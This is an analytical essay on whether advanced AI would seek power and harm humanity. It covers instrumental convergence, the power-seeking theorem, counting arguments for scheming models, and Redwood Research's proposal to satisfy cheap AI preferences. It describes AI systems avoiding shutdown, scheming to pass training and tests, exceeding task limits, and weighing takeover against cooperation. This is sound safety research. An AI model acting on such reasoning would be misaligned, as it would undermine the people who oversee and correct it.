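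Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what else it cares about. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The agent also has to look for useful things to acquire. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post, asks what would happen if you picked a mind at random from all those able to run a paperclip factory. It predicts that most would run the factory just well enough to pass your test, and that one with nothing left to do might shut down or think about something unrelated. A commenter replied that any program that plans backwards from an outcome it prefers can work out that power would open up more outcomes. Developers want programs that plan, so the reply is a good one for the systems they are likely to build. But if it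 is right, convergence depends on how a system makes decisions as well as on its goal.

The largest step in the argument is from an AI system seeking some power to it causing a catastrophe. Most people want some money, but very few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes the same objection to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about "survival stories", ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. In two of these stories, AI never becomes extremely powerful, because of technical barriers or because people ban the research. In the others it does, but either its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that AI systems' goals will keep us safe, partly because of instrumental convergence. Svarc answers that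 a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. The argument works only if, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is a system's best way of achieving everything it cares about, even when this destroys humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection and accept that AI systems may not want power strongly enough to seek human extinction, just as a state that seeks power may still give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. Besides extinction, their definition of destruction includes cases where the population falls drastically for thousands of years or where people survive but can't control their own future. More goals are incompatible with human control than with human survival, so any estimate of the share of goals that are dangerous depends on whether loss of control counts as dangerous.

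Defenders of the catastrophic claim often say that AI systems will be misaligned, and that misaligned systems would pursue power as far as they could. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The catastrophic argument works only if systems care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. He doubts that training will produce such extreme errors in systems that understand language well. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

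The conversation shows that a model can recognise limits its user didn't mention. It is weak evidence that an agent would stay within its limits while trying to finish a task, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly exceeded theirs.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. They model a world with a finite number of states, in which an agent moves between states and gets a reward in each one. They keep the layout of the world fixed and ask what the best behaviour would be under different reward functions, which assign a numerical reward to every state.

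Suppose an agent can enter state A at once and stay there forever, or enter a hub. From the hub it can go on to B, C or D, and it must then stay where it is. Only the reward in the final state matters. If the four rewards are independent random draws from one continuous distribution, there are 24 equally likely ways to rank them. A comes top in 6 of these and one of the hub's three states comes top in the other 18, so

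$$P(\text{the hub is best})=\frac{18}{24}=\frac{3}{4}$$

The agent goes to the hub only because the hub leads to more places. If A stands for being switched off, avoiding shutdown is best under three quarters of the reward functions in this example.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

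Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state's reward, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of the hub is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

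The theorem uses "most reward functions" in a special sense, which doesn't assume that rewards are independent random draws. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, for any set of reward values, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour that action as favour the alternative. For example, giving 10 to A and 3, 2 and 1 to B, C and D makes A best. Swapping A's reward with B's makes the hub best, and the same swap works for every assignment of these numbers that makes A best. The definition guarantees only that the action does at least as well as the alternative in at least half the assignments, though in this example the hub is better in three quarters of them.

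The result applies to much larger worlds. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of others. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid an immediate death under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

More power isn't always better for the agent, however. Turner and colleagues describe a world where one move leads towards three possible final states and another leads towards only two of those three. If each final state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first position has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the move towards greater power is a detour unless the extra state has the highest reward, which happens only a third of the time.

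The proof applies to optimal behaviour in worlds the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything. They also say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some assignments of rewards are more likely than others. The hub's three-quarters share is therefore not the chance that a trained system will prefer the hub.

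### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't show that agents would try to disempower humanity, which is the part of the argument that most needs support. It shows that many agents have a reason to avoid being switched off, which matters a great deal if they are already trying to disempower humanity. The theorem counts an agent as powerful if it is well placed to achieve whatever it wants, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power too. Turner and colleagues suggest that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture.

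Thorstad also describes a way to reverse the result, which he calls Dreamland. It replaces the state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If A in the example becomes 100 such states, the hub offers 3 of the 103 possible endings, so it is best only about 3% of the time. By the same theorem, harmless behaviour is now usually best. A defender might say that no sensible agent would care about the differences between a hundred ways of counting sheep. Thorstad agrees, but then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states it can reach, including in the original example.

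This objection counts against the claim that most goals are dangerous, because the dangerous share depends on how finely someone divides up the world. But it doesn't show that shutdown and survival should be treated alike, since an agent that stays switched on can do many different things, and many goals distinguish between them. To find out how many goals do, we would have to look at the goals themselves, because counting states isn't enough.

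Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting reassigned rewards doesn't show which values an agent is likely to have. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out honest, because his upbringing and his ability to learn gave him his values. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't have made him more likely to become a criminal. The theorem's claim about the share of reward functions still stands, but the objection undermines using that share to make a forecast.

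### What random goals favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds that the agent would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve its own desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open.

A small calculation shows why random desires favour certainty. Suppose an agent can have outcome W, have outcome X, or toss a coin between Y and Z, and its values for the four outcomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the coin toss is worth m on average, it is the best option only when W and X are both worth less than m, which has a probability of m². The average of m² over all possible values of Y and Z is

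$$\mathbb{E}[m^2]=\frac14+\frac1{24}=\frac7{24}\approx 0.29$$

so the agent tosses the coin 29% of the time rather than a third of the time. Averages are rarely extreme, and the best of several options usually is. This tendency is real but slight, and nothing in it requires the agent to gain control over anyone.

Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might not keep an agent's options open, since it would leave fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that agents would be dangerously power-seeking without assuming more about what they want. An online commenter objected that most random desires would make an agent gather resources early to use later. Gallow replied that this depends partly on whether the agent sticks to its original plan or makes a new decision at each step, and that he wasn't at all confident about what an agent with random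 desires would do.

Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author challenge his finding about preserving desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Both claims could be true, since a tendency can hold for most random desires without being a requirement of rationality.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to instrumental convergence. He defines power by the set of lotteries (outcomes with known probabilities) that an agent can choose from. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the stronger position also offers something better than every lottery in the weaker one, whichever outcomes the agent prefers, practically every agent will choose it and accept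 at least a small risk to get there. Staying alive usually gives an agent more lotteries, because a surviving agent could often do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then the question of which option gives more power may have no answer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. His proof compares two abilities an agent could have when there are four possible outcomes. The first is to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second is to raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected value that two different agents can get from each ability.

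| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict which ability a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

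Tarsney expects convergence to predict much more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with such power. In a world more like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't control everything, convergence may predict very little. He also notes that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

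### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Even an agent with a chance at absolute power has to compare it with what it could get peacefully. Let 1 be the value to the agent of complete control, 0 the value of a failed attempt, and v the value of cooperating. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent gains by trying only when

$$p>v$$

An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can make only a tiny fraction of that number with human permission, so v is close to 0 and acting without permission may be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. If the agent only wants a high score on its current task, v could be close to 1.

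*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes that developers take advantage of this by finding out what unintended preferences a system has and satisfying those that take few resources to satisfy, as long as nobody catches the system acting dangerously. The post compares these preferences to hunger, which leads most people to steal if they can't eat any other way but threatens no one when they are well fed. If cooperation gives the system 99% of what it wants, and it is 90% confident that the developers will keep their promise, then v is about 0.89. The system would need better than an 89% chance of success before it tried to take over.

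The proposal also shows why sorting goals into safe and dangerous ones is difficult. A system that wants a high score is easy to satisfy, unless it wants the score as a way to gain influence over future models. A system may have both kinds of preference, and satisfying the easy ones would leave it free to concentrate on the others. Developers also have to find out what the system wants. When the post's author tried the procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one trial it reluctantly chose a charity donation.

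Redwood does not expect the method to keep working once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity. One possible reason is that, under the inequality, even a system with modest wants would do slightly better by taking over if v is 0.99 and a takeover is 99.9% likely to succeed. Limiting how much a system can want makes its goal safer, but the system may still seek control to make sure it gets what it wants.

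### Goals about the near future

An agent that cares only about the near future has less use for power. In the example with the hub, suppose the agent considers only the next reward, and that the hub has a random reward of its own. The three states beyond the hub then don't affect the agent's choice. It compares only the reward in A with the reward in the hub, so the chance that the hub is better falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

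Less extreme impatience can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent values a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today, and it could build a factory that would give it 1,000 times as much after 100 days. It would value the factory at

$$1000\times0.9^{100}\approx0.027$$

and would rather have a reward of 1 now. Most plans for gaining control of the world involve this kind of long investment.

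This is a reason to expect fewer takeovers, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as the Hugging Face attack shows. Impatience might also make a system more dangerous if it could already expand very quickly, because it would be less willing to slow down to keep the Earth habitable.

### What it would cost to spare humanity

The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives several reasons why an AI completely indifferent to humans would not leave us alone. Living things contain energy it could use. It might take the sun's energy instead, but then the Earth would freeze. And people who have built one superintelligent system could build another, which might become a rival. Horses survived the invention of the car because some people like having them around, and the author says we could survive the same way, but only if the AI likes having us around.

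A commenter replied that the author should have considered the amounts involved. By this commenter's guess, killing everyone would gain a powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If w is the importance the AI gives to human survival compared with everything else it could do with all its resources, and c is the share of its resources that sparing us would cost, then it will spare us when

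$$w>c$$

If c is one billionth, an AI that gave human survival one millionth of its concern would care a thousand times more than it needed to. A trillionth of human societies' resources would be about $100 a year, and they spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment and respecting gods that most people don't believe in.

Indifference is therefore a much stronger condition than it may seem. An AI that cared almost entirely about paperclips could still leave humanity alive if it also cared even slightly about people. But a slight dislike of people would be just as decisive against human survival.

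The commenter still thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. AI systems at war with one another might need every resource at once, and a fairly weak system might kill people because it had no other way to control them. An AI might also have a goal that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. In these cases, sparing humanity would take much more than a billionth of the AI's resources, or the AI would have another reason to kill.

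The author answered that the post was only about a completely indifferent AI, and that getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The author thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but that it might then replace us with an improved copy. An AI's concern would therefore protect us only if it were for the people who actually exist. The commenter's estimate of what sparing us would take is a guess, but modest concern of this kind would be enough unless the estimate is too low by a very large factor.

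### Goals that are almost right

The post also mentions the fragility of value, the claim that human values have many parts and that a future shaped by a goal missing one important part could be worth very little. Goertzel doubted this claim.

If a system ignores something people value, how much is lost depends on how their values combine. Suppose people value health and freedom, and a system that counts only health divides 100 units of resources between them. It spends x = 100 on health and y = 0 on freedom. If the true value of the result is √(xy), so that each is worthless without the other, the best possible value is 50 and the system achieves 0. If the true value is √x + √y, the best possible value is about 14.1 and the system achieves 10, or 71% of it. Human values could be fragile in some respects and robust in others.

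In both versions of this example, the people are alive and healthy. The fragility of value is mainly a reason to fear that a nearly correct goal would lead to a bad future rather than to extinction. Such a goal threatens survival when it lacks the part that protects people, or when it is aimed at a substitute for them. A participant in the discussion argued that such substitutes become more dangerous as systems become more capable. A weak system with the goal of seeing smiling faces might have to keep people happy, while a much stronger one could manufacture the faces.

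## Why counting goals does not yield a probability

The share of possible goals that are deadly equals the chance of getting a deadly one only if training is equally likely to produce each goal, and nobody has observed training work that way. People who argue that most possible goals are deadly, so an AI would probably have a deadly one, usually treat all goals as equally likely because they don't know which ones training favours.

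### The principle of indifference

This move relies on the principle of indifference. If you know of nothing that favours any of n possibilities, you give each one a probability of 1/n. If k of them have some property, you give that property a probability of k/n. For example, if a ring is in one of ten identical boxes, you should think there is a 10% chance it's in the nearest one.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope point out that people make dice to land on each side a sixth of the time, and that if ordinary coins were unfair we would use something else to make random choices. So the fairness of dice and coins doesn't confirm the principle. The principle fails even for dice if you list the possibilities differently. A falling die can turn to any angle, and if every resting angle were equally likely, dice would often end up balanced on a corner. The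 principle would also give every event a probability of 50% if the only possibilities you listed were that it happens and that it doesn't.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is invalid and say most philosophers agree. Yet something like it is hard to give up. If all you know is that one of the 1,000 houses in a town has a gas leak, you would be surprised if someone insisted it was almost certainly the third house on Mill Lane. There is an obvious way to count houses, but the principle causes trouble when there are several ways to count and none is obviously right.

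### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. A triangle with three equal sides has its corners on a circle of radius r. If you draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

Each side of the triangle has length r√3. A chord at distance x from the centre has length

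$$2\sqrt{r^2-x^2}$$

so it is longer than a side exactly when x is less than r/2. The probability of that depends on how you draw the chord.

| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | The second point lands on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | The point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
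| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord | The point is within r/2 of the centre, an area a quarter the size of the whole | 1/4 |

All three methods apply the principle of indifference, but to different things: points on the circle, distances along a radius, and points inside the circle. Nothing in the question favours one method, but the question has an answer once you know how somebody will draw the chord. If they spin a pointer twice and join the two places where it stops, they will get a long chord a third of the time.

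The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a way to rescue the principle of indifference, though Belrose and Pope, who discuss his proposal, don't accept it. When one thing explains another, he would apply the principle only to the first. The pointer's two stops explain the chord, so he would treat the stops as equally likely and work out the chances for chords from there. This would support counting goals only if an AI's goals explained its behaviour and nothing more basic explained its goals. Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, so they deny that goals play this role. Even a goal realist would have to accept that a network's initial parameters and training explain its goals, so under Huemer's rule we would start with those.

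### Three ways to count goals

People could count goals as sentences, as computer programs, or as settings of a network's parameters, and the share of friendly goals depends on which they choose.

When possible goals are listed as sentences, the share that are friendly depends on the vocabulary. In a later discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that a list beginning "The goal is aardvark" and "The goal is abacus" is far longer than a list containing only "The goal is helpfulness". Friendly goals seem rare on this count, but they would be common in a language with one word for all physical objects and thousands of words for different kinds of kindness.

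With programs, shorter descriptions get a larger share. Suppose a computer reads its goal from a string of 20 bits, each a one or a zero. If describing a goal takes k bits and the computer ignores the rest, the other 20 − k bits can be anything, so the number of strings that produce that goal is

$$2^{20-k}$$

A goal that takes 5 bits gets 32,768 strings, and one that takes 10 bits gets only 1,024. But which goals are short depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for helpfulness would give that goal a large share of the strings, while in most languages defining helpfulness would take a very long program.

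If we count parameter settings, each goal's share depends on how the network works. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, each a whole number from 1 to 6. It helps people if the product of the two numbers is even and makes paperclips if it is odd. Giving the two goals equal weight gives helping people a share of 1/2. But the product is odd only when both numbers are odd, which is true of 9 of the 36 settings. Giving each setting equal weight therefore gives helping people a share of 3/4.

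If there are infinitely many possible goals, the share that are deadly is undefined until someone chooses a measure, a rule for how much weight each part of the list gets. Half of all whole numbers seem to be even if you list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. But if you list the same numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only a third seem to be even. Likewise, if infinitely many goals are friendly and infinitely many are deadly, you can get any share you like by reordering the list. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, accepts that an infinite goal space needs a measure, and notes that a network on a real computer has finitely many possible parameter settings, so one could in principle count them.

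### Two counting arguments for schemers

Carlsmith's report is about schemers, which he defines as models that do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. It could earn a high reward because it values gold coins, because it values something that nearly always comes with them, or because it values the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole future, as long as doing well in training is a good way for it to gain power. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward.

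Carlsmith describes a "strict counting argument", which moves directly from this to the conclusion that, other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer. He doesn't endorse it, because it seems to assume that every individual model is equally likely, and gradient descent might favour one class of models over the other. He compares this to a man called Bob choosing a restaurant. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but he prefers Mexican food, he may well go to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know what he likes, it is tempting to divide our probability between types of food rather than between individual restaurants.

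Carlsmith gives most weight to a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so unless we have a strong reason to think training won't produce one, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters a little in this argument. Carlsmith would give less weight to the idea that a model might do well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, because few goals would lead to that. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

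Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that a model would scheme if it is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained by ordinary methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. The estimate also accounts for reasons to expect training to work against schemers.

He also shows why a huge count may be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number that remain. After 100 steps the ratio is

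$$2^{100}\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{100}=1$$

and a large training run might have over a million steps. Carlsmith made up the ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, and he got the number of steps from an informal conversation. The calculation also assumes that training has some reason to prefer the non-schemer. If a schemer and an honest model gave the same answers equally quickly, they would earn the same reward, and extra steps wouldn't help to separate them.

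### The same argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training data but does badly on new data. A network has to follow a fairly specific rule to do well on new data, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on new data. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce one.

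People once took this argument seriously. Belrose and Pope say that before deep learning, it was common to assume that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit. A standard textbook from 2006 argues that infinitely many complicated curves pass exactly through a given set of points, but nearly all of them are useless for predicting the next point.

They work through the numbers for an experiment that Caballero and colleagues published in 2022, in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million possible problems, and the answer can be any of 19,999 numbers. The training data contained 992 problems. A function that gives the right answers to those can give any answers at all to the rest, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

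$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. It is possible to put a limit on it by hand. Let N be the number of new problems, 99,999,008. A function picked at random from those that fit gets each new problem right once in 19,999 times. There are 2ᴺ possible sets of problems it could get right, and for any set that contains at least half of them, the chance of getting exactly that set is at most (1/19,999)^(N/2). So

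$$\text{share}\le 2^{N}\left(\frac{1}{19{,}999}\right)^{N/2}<10^{-184{,}000{,}000}$$

If training picked evenly from the functions that fit the training data, nobody would see a network learn to add, but networks do learn to solve new problems correctly. Under even picking, larger networks would also do worse, because they can represent more of the useless functions. But Belrose and Pope say that wider networks usually do better on new data and never do worse, at least when developers adjust the training settings to the network's width.

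An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, described in the same essay, shows that networks can represent the useless functions. The researchers trained a network to sort data into two classes, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Ordinary training found a network that was right on 98.5% of the test data. The researchers then changed the loss function to reward networks for failing on data outside the training set. This produced networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test data right. These bad networks were usually close to the good one in parameter space, yet ordinary training didn't end up at any of them.

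The researchers found bad solutions near the good one, but they had searched for them, so the experiment doesn't show that bad solutions outnumber good ones among the settings of the network's parameters. But together with the addition example, it shows that you can't predict what training will find by counting the functions that fit the data.

### Whether anyone could have known beforehand

Carlsmith replied in the discussion on the EA Forum version of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He accepts that hazy reasoning would have led people to give a lot of weight to overfitting before they had any evidence, but he thinks that would have been reasonable. In his view, someone who knew all the faults of the principle of indifference but nothing about neural networks shouldn't have been very surprised to learn that the networks overfit.

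He extends his restaurant example to show why one failure doesn't discredit this way of reasoning. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know only that Bob ate out on Saturday, you should think he quite likely had Chinese food. Then you learn that he played golf the week before, in a town with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. You would have guessed the cinema and been wrong, but it isn't clear that this should change your mind about the restaurant.

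This defends the hazy argument well, but not the strict one. Somebody who thought overfitting had a 60% chance made a mistake that careful forecasters often make. But taking the count literally would have meant putting the chance of learning to add below one in 10 to the power of 184 million. Anyone who was wrong by that much should stop believing that training picks evenly from the functions that fit.

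The history also gives some reason for concern, because researchers had to work out how to prevent overfitting, for example by collecting more data or penalising large parameters. They could do this because overfitting shows up as soon as someone tests the network on new data. If scheming turned out to be a similar problem, developers might encounter it before they had a remedy, and a scheming model would try to pass their tests.

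### What good generalisation says about schemers

Belrose and Pope also argue more directly from the success of neural networks that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that "generalize the way humans want". If this bias applied to goals as well as skills, it would be evidence against schemers.

Carlsmith replied in the EA Forum discussion that this would be a different kind of argument. If you had seen Bob in another city go out of his way to find a Mexican restaurant among many Chinese ones, you would have learned something about his taste in food, whereas you learned nothing about it from the golf. To argue this way about AI, one has to identify a property that training favors and show that non-schemers have it and schemers don't.

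It isn't obvious what that property would be. A network that learned only to repeat its training answers would fail on a new addition problem, but a schemer would add correctly to look useful. A schemer might also be entirely consistent, pursuing the same final goal during training and afterwards. Researchers usually test a network on new examples of the same kind as those it trained on, and a capable schemer would have good reason to do well on them. High test scores therefore show that training finds general skills, but we can infer much less from them about why the system uses those skills.

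This limits the parody but doesn't make the counting argument sound. Anyone who wants to predict that training will produce schemers still has to explain why it would favour them over other models, or favour neither, and counting the possible schemers doesn't explain that.

### Functions and parameter settings

A more technical reply is that the parody counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Training adjusts parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and others defend a corrected version of the counting argument along these lines in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

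Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of parameters. A general rule for addition uses 200 of them, and the other 800 have no effect. Memorising the training answers uses 600, and each setting of the remaining 400 produces a different set of answers to new problems.

| What gets counted | General rule | Memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 2⁴⁰⁰ |
| Parameter settings | 2⁸⁰⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁰ |

Almost all of the functions memorise, but the general rule accounts for almost all of the settings because it leaves so many bits free. Counting settings would therefore have led people to expect networks to learn to add, so the parody is not an objection to this way of counting.

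Byrnes argues in the same discussion that such a count still points towards bad goals. A complete specification of "The goal is helpfulness" has to define helpfulness. A specification that stops after "The goal is" is shorter, and the system would then take its goal from whatever random bits came next in its memory. He sees counting goals and preferring simple ones as two versions of the same argument, since simpler specifications leave more bits free.

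Another participant asked what the counting still contributed. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but you can be confident that it lands heads close to 60% of the time, because guesses near 60% are far more probable than the rest. If some goals are much more probable than others, you can learn very little from how many there are. The participant suggested that "counting argument" is a confusing name if people use it for any correct calculation of probabilities.

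Byrnes also limits the argument to systems that are able to scheme. Networks with random parameters can't plan a deception, and neither could GPT-2. He accepts that counting is evidence against the ability to scheme, other things equal, but he thinks the question about a powerful AI is what it will want given that it has this ability. He also agrees that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it to some degree. He thinks counting gives negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

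Counting settings is clearly better than counting functions. But no one understands large networks well enough to count the settings that would make one a schemer, so in practice people have to guess the result. Gradient descent also doesn't choose evenly among settings. It starts from a particular kind of random setting and moves in small steps, so it favors settings that are easy to reach over equally good ones that are harder to reach.

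### Almost any way of counting

A participant in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defended counting by arguing that most goals are misaligned under every well-defined measure that seems reasonable. If so, we don't need to know which measure is right to conclude that friendly goals are rare. In Bertrand's problem, the choice of method does matter, because the probability of a long chord can be as low as 1/4 or as high as 1/2.

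The first difficulty is that this argument still relies on counting, now of measures instead of goals. Saying that friendly goals are rare under "almost any" measure requires a way to decide which measures are reasonable and how much weight each gets. Calling a measure unnatural because it gives friendly goals a large share would build the conclusion into the choice of measures.

A property can be extremely rare among the possible results of a process and still be very common among the actual ones. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain tissue. It would be hard to find a natural-looking measure on DNA sequences that made legs common. Yet mice, crows and chimpanzees all have legs, because evolution doesn't draw evenly from the possible sequences,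 and legs help animals survive and reproduce.

The comparison shows that we can't infer how common friendly AI will be from the set of possibilities, because that depends on the process that produces the AI. It doesn't show that friendly AI will be common. Legs became common because selection favoured them, and nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours sparing humanity in the same way.

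A measure probably makes friendly goals likely only if somebody puts a great deal of specific information about people into it, as a defender could point out. But developers do supply such information when they train language models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward them for answers that people like. This may still be the wrong information, or a system could learn it without coming to care about people.

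The reply is also hard to reconcile with what neural networks already do. Another participant in the same discussion asked why it wouldn't equally rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and helpful assistants. Under most simple measures, nearly all networks are useless for these purposes. Assistants whose instruction training was only in English can even follow instructions in other languages. The participant thought superintelligent AI might still kill everyone for other reasons, but found "you don't get what you want out of training" unconvincing as a general objection to deep learning.

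### The comparison with arguments against evolution

Gyges likens counting goals to creationist arguments, which sometimes put the odds of a biological structure arising by chance at one in 10⁷⁷ or one in 10¹⁵⁰. These are the odds of getting the whole structure at once. Gyges says this is like arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. But the proteins that detect red and green light in our eyes are about 96% the same, so getting one from the other is fairly easy, even though getting either from scratch would be almost impossible.

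The same mistake can make a working technology look impossible. Gyges cites a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that no practical method could learn human-like intelligence from data. To illustrate the difficulty, they say that a 15-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges answers that this kind of argument would also rule out phone autocorrect, which works because it doesn't check every possibility, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

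Some predictions of doom count possible outcomes instead of possible minds. Gyges quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI that kept people around would still change them, as humans turned wolves into dogs, because we wouldn't be its favourite things "among all things it could create". Here too, the number of things an AI could create matters only if its preferences are more or less random, and they wouldn't be if training had given it a particular attachment to people as they are.

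The comparison is strong evidence that a large space doesn't make success hopeless, but it is weaker when applied to goals. Natural selection acts on whether a protein works, since an animal with a broken one may die. Training acts on behaviour, and affects goals only as far as they change behaviour during training. Red and green vision show how a process of small steps finds things that work, but not which goal it will find when several work equally well. Biologists also know how evolution turned out, whereas nobody has yet trained the systems the argument is about.

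Gyges also objects that a count can make people immune to evidence. If the odds against a friendly mind are two to the power of a million, no number of reassuring experiments seems enough. But if each step of training halves the bad options, as in Carlsmith's illustrative rule, a million steps would cancel even these odds. The rule may be far too generous. That depends on how well training separates good goals from bad ones, which experiments can help to establish.

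### How much a count is worth

A simple formula shows when a count matters. Let s be the share of bad goals on some list, and let q be your confidence that training works like an even draw from that list. Let t be the chance of a bad goal if training doesn't work that way, judging by everything else you know about it. Then

$$P(\text{bad goal})=q\,s+(1-q)\,t$$

Suppose 99% of possible goals are bad (s), and the chance of a bad goal is 10% if training does not pick evenly among them (t). Someone who is 90% confident that training picks evenly should put the chance of a bad goal at about 90%. Someone who has studied training and is only 5% confident that it picks evenly should put the chance at about 14%, even though both agree on how many goals are bad.

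The number of possible goals hardly matters in either case. If s rises from 99% to 99.9999%, the answer for the person whose q is 5% goes up by about 0.05 percentage points. If the share of bad goals is the same, a list of two to the power of a trillion goals is no more alarming than a list of a few hundred.

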